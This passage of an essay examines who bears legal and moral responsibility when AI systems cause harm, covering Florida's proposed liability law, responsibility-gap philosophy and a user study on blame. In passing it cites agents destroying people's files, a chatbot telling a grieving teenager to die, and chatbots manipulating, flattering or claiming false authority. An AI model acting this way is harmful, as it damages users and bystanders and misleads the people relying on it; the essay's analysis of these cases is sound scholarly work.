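The criminal investigation, which is separate from Florida's civil suit, was still under way in September, and the state does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff by early December 2026. Uthmeier has proposed a law to punish companies whose AI takes part in a crime, arguing that "AI is not a silent tool" (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports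 that legislators will not consider it before March unless somebody calls a special session. His office has not released the full wording, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The most important detail will be what state of mind prosecutors would have to prove. The proposal also suggests that existing law may not reach OpenAI's conduct. Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) reports that Ikner's own trial will not begin until June 2027.

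### Judging people by objective standards

If liability depends on intention and an AI has none, people might escape liability by handing their work to one. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI programs, not on the programs themselves. They propose judging the programs' behaviour, and therefore those people and companies, by objective standards.

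Ayres and Balkin describe two ways a court can judge harm that nobody intended. It can ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. Or it can ascribe an intention, by presuming that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also argue that replacing a human agent with software should not lower a person's duty of care. For example, if a company would be liable for fraud when a human salesperson lied, it should also be liable when a program makes the same false statement.

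The proposal works well in civil law, where objective standards are already common. It would help with Ramakrishnan's example of the fraudulent AI sales agent. It also fits unpredictable models, because a court can judge how much risk a company took without establishing a state of mind behind each output.

Presuming intention is much more dangerous in criminal law. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution must prove intent. Legislatures can still create crimes that don't require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had failed to. His fine was $250. A similar offence for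 running dangerous agents without basic isolation might be reasonable if the penalties stayed modest, but long prison sentences would be hard to defend on the same basis.

### Punishing the machine

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider the more radical idea of punishing the AI itself. They examine what they call hard AI crimes, where an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no human is guilty enough to punish.

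Abbott and Sarch take the case for punishing the AI itself seriously. A conviction could express public condemnation and acknowledge the wrong done to the victim. It could also deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system. The obvious objection is that a program has no mind and deserves no punishment. They reply that we already convict corporations, which have no minds apart from those of their staff, and that the law could similarly attribute a guilty state of mind to an AI.

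They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not worth it, because it could weaken criminal law's message about human guilt and might encourage claims that AI systems should have rights. They prefer modest extensions of criminal law aimed at people, such as offences of careless design or operation, together with wider civil liability. They also consider requiring a named person to answer for a system.

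Their conclusion seems right for another reason too. The comparison between a model and a corporation is weaker than it looks because a company, unlike a model, has money to pay a fine and managers who can change how it behaves. Deleting a model's weights would deter only its owners, whom a court can fine directly.

Few cases lack a human decision worth examining. In 2014 a group of Swiss artists gave a program a weekly budget in bitcoin and let it buy things at random from an online black market. It bought ecstasy, among other things. The artists had chosen the market, although nobody had chosen the drug. The police seized the exhibits, and the prosecutor dropped the case because displaying the drugs had served public debate. Without that excuse, recklessness would have been a natural charge.

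### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

A person the law can't convict may still deserve moral blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people deserve blame for something only if they had enough control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. We don't blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning, or a host who serves food that a supplier secretly poisoned.

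In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, it can act in ways that its manufacturer and operator could not have predicted and cannot control. He argued that it would be unjust to blame them for those acts, and that the machine cannot properly be blamed either. Society would therefore have to give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

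Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use. A typical language model's weights stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same model thousands of times before release. In this respect the developer is better placed than Matthias's manufacturer, although sampling, users' unexpected requests and long tasks limit what testing can show.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon that chooses its own targets kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may not be to blame if they warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly. The officer who sent it did not choose those targets, and blaming the officer seems less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who acts independently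 but isn't fully responsible. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Even if he is right that nobody deserves blame for the killing, this does not excuse the people who created the situation.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci broadened the discussion in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by arguing that "responsibility" means several things, and that AI can undermine each of them separately. The examples in the table are not theirs.

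| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A well-tested agent destroys a stranger's files once in a million uses |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the act to the people it affected | A hospital's staff cannot say why their software ranked a patient last |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a public decision to citizens | A benefits office cannot explain why its system rejected a claim |
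| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job and are able to do it | Anthropic and the firm that built its tests misunderstood each other about internet access |

Distinguishing several responsibility gaps is more useful than describing a single one, because the remedies differ. Better logs may help people explain what happened, but they will not make anyone culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep systems responsive to relevant human reasons, and to ensure that at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. That would have been good advice for Anthropic's security tests.

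### Three replies

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). An officer cannot predict everything a human subordinate will do, but can still be responsible for what happens because the officer gave the order and could have withheld it. Himmelreich argues that someone who sends out an autonomous weapon can have control in much the same way. For a language model, the corresponding decisions are to release it, give it permissions and leave it running.

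Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our practices of holding people responsible are more flexible than the argument for a responsibility gap assumes. We can ask someone to justify a decision, treat an act as revealing their character, or impose a sanction to improve their future conduct, and these practices have different requirements. Tigard thinks some of them can extend to machines, at least when the aim is to correct the machine. Developers do correct models by retraining them, but this gives the victim no explanation or apology, so a company that only retrained its model would leave out most of what people want from responsibility.

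In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when they arise or shown why they would be bad if they did. He responds to two worries, that gaps would have harmful consequences and that they would violate the rules of just war. People already suffer accidents that are nobody's fault, and a society can compensate victims and require precautions without blaming anyone.

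### A developer who knows the rate

Suppose tests show that an agent destroys somebody's files once in 100,000 uses, and the developer expects a million uses. The developer can expect about ten such incidents but cannot know which uses will cause them.

If an affordable confirmation step would prevent most of these losses and the developer leaves it out to save money, the developer is to blame, because it controlled the release and knew enough about the risk. Being unable to predict each deletion is no more of an excuse than not knowing who will be hit is for a man who drops bricks from a bridge without looking. Himmelreich is right about this case, and Matthias's argument fails because it requires the developer to predict individual deletions, when knowing their rate is enough for blame. A developer that avoided measuring the rate would be no less to blame, since its ignorance would be its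 own fault.

Suppose the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, released an agent that does far more good than harm, and told customers how often it fails. Ten people still lose their files. Nobody seems to deserve blame, so there is literally a culpability gap. Königs can reply that the same is true of a vaccine with a rare side effect, and that nobody calls for a new theory of responsibility for vaccines.

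The comparison with vaccines is less reassuring when the people harmed weren't using the system. Patients who take a vaccine accept a risk in return for protection, but Li and colleagues found that most reported victims of generative AI were not users. Someone who got no benefit from the agent has a stronger claim to compensation, and more reason to ask who gave the developer permission to take that risk. It can be possible to decide whether compensation is owed and who permitted the risk even if nobody acted wrongly.

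Gap theorists also have a point about harms that look like wrongs. When a chatbot tells a grieving teenager to die, the message would be vicious if a person had written it. The developer can explain the failure rate and why it released the model, but it may be unable to say why this message appeared in this conversation. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap roughly as a case where nobody is responsible for something a human would be responsible for doing. Blaming the developer as fully as if an employee had typed the message would overstate its guilt.

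In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described an attitude between blame and indifference. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a special kind of regret, and we would think less of him if he felt no more than a bystander would. Similarly, a developer whose carefully built product did serious harm can owe the victim an apology, an explanation and practical help. Pointing out that the failure was within the expected rate would be a poor response.

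Guilt and blame are harder to assign in large organisations, because one team may know the failure rate, another may set the agent's permissions and a third may decide the release date. Each can truthfully say that it lacked either the knowledge or the control. The same problem arises with any complicated product, and the solution is mostly to give one person both the test results and the authority to stop the release.

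### After somebody replaces the model

The case against blame is strongest when the system changes after its maker has finished working on it. Happe and colleagues give the example of a hacking tool whose safeguards fail once somebody installs a more capable model. They argue that blaming the maker for a failure it could not have anticipated would retroactively hold it accountable for harm it had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent.

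Happe and colleagues allow that the maker's role may still carry some responsibility. The maker should presumably warn users and issue a fix once it learns of the problem, and it could deserve blame if it doesn't.

They contrast this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory that everyone who causally contributes to a harm through a network of individually innocent acts is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden. The advantage is that each party has to explain its own actions and can't just blame the next company in the chain. But the theory is too harsh as a standard for blame, because it starts by treating the careful toolmaker like the person who installed the new model without testing it.

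That person often deserves the most blame. Happe and colleagues also suggest that a user who delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, provided the model and the tool contain no hidden malicious features. But if the provider upgrades the model without changing its name, the user may not know that anything has changed. The provider knows about the replacement and can compare the two versions, as in the deleted-records case, although it may not know about every tool built on its model.

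The excuse will also weaken with time. Developers now know that a more capable model can get around safeguards that worked on an older one. A toolmaker in 2026 can't foresee exactly how that will happen, but it can foresee that somebody will switch models, and it can block the tool from running with untested ones. If that restriction is easy to remove, users who remove it take on more of the responsibility.

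### Whom people blame

Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, and so do ordinary users. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants conversations in which a chatbot manipulated or misled its user, each paired with a neutral version, and asked who was responsible. The answers varied with the kind of chatbot behaviour.

| Scenario | Blamed the model | Blamed the company | Blamed the user |
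|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's reasoning was opaque | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| The chatbot claimed a false authority | 8 | 22 | 2 |

Participants who blamed the company tended to think somebody had designed the behaviour or allowed it for profit. Those who blamed the model cited its bias or nature. When a chatbot flattered its user excessively, six participants held the user responsible, one of whom complained about users who "just blindly trust" it. Two participants blamed nobody for the false claim of authority. Another thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

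The sample is small and mostly young, and the participants judged written scenarios in which nobody died or lost a business. A difference between 13 and 11 means very little. The larger shift between the two scenarios does suggest that people blame the company less when the behaviour looks like something the model does by itself. Shi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on deceptive website designs, where users overwhelmingly blamed the business.

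A company could exploit that tendency by describing a failure as emergent or mysterious. Its customers might then be angry at the model, which cannot apologise or pay compensation. But very few participants in these two scenarios blamed the user, so a company that answered such complaints by calling its chatbot a neutral tool would probably persuade hardly any of them.
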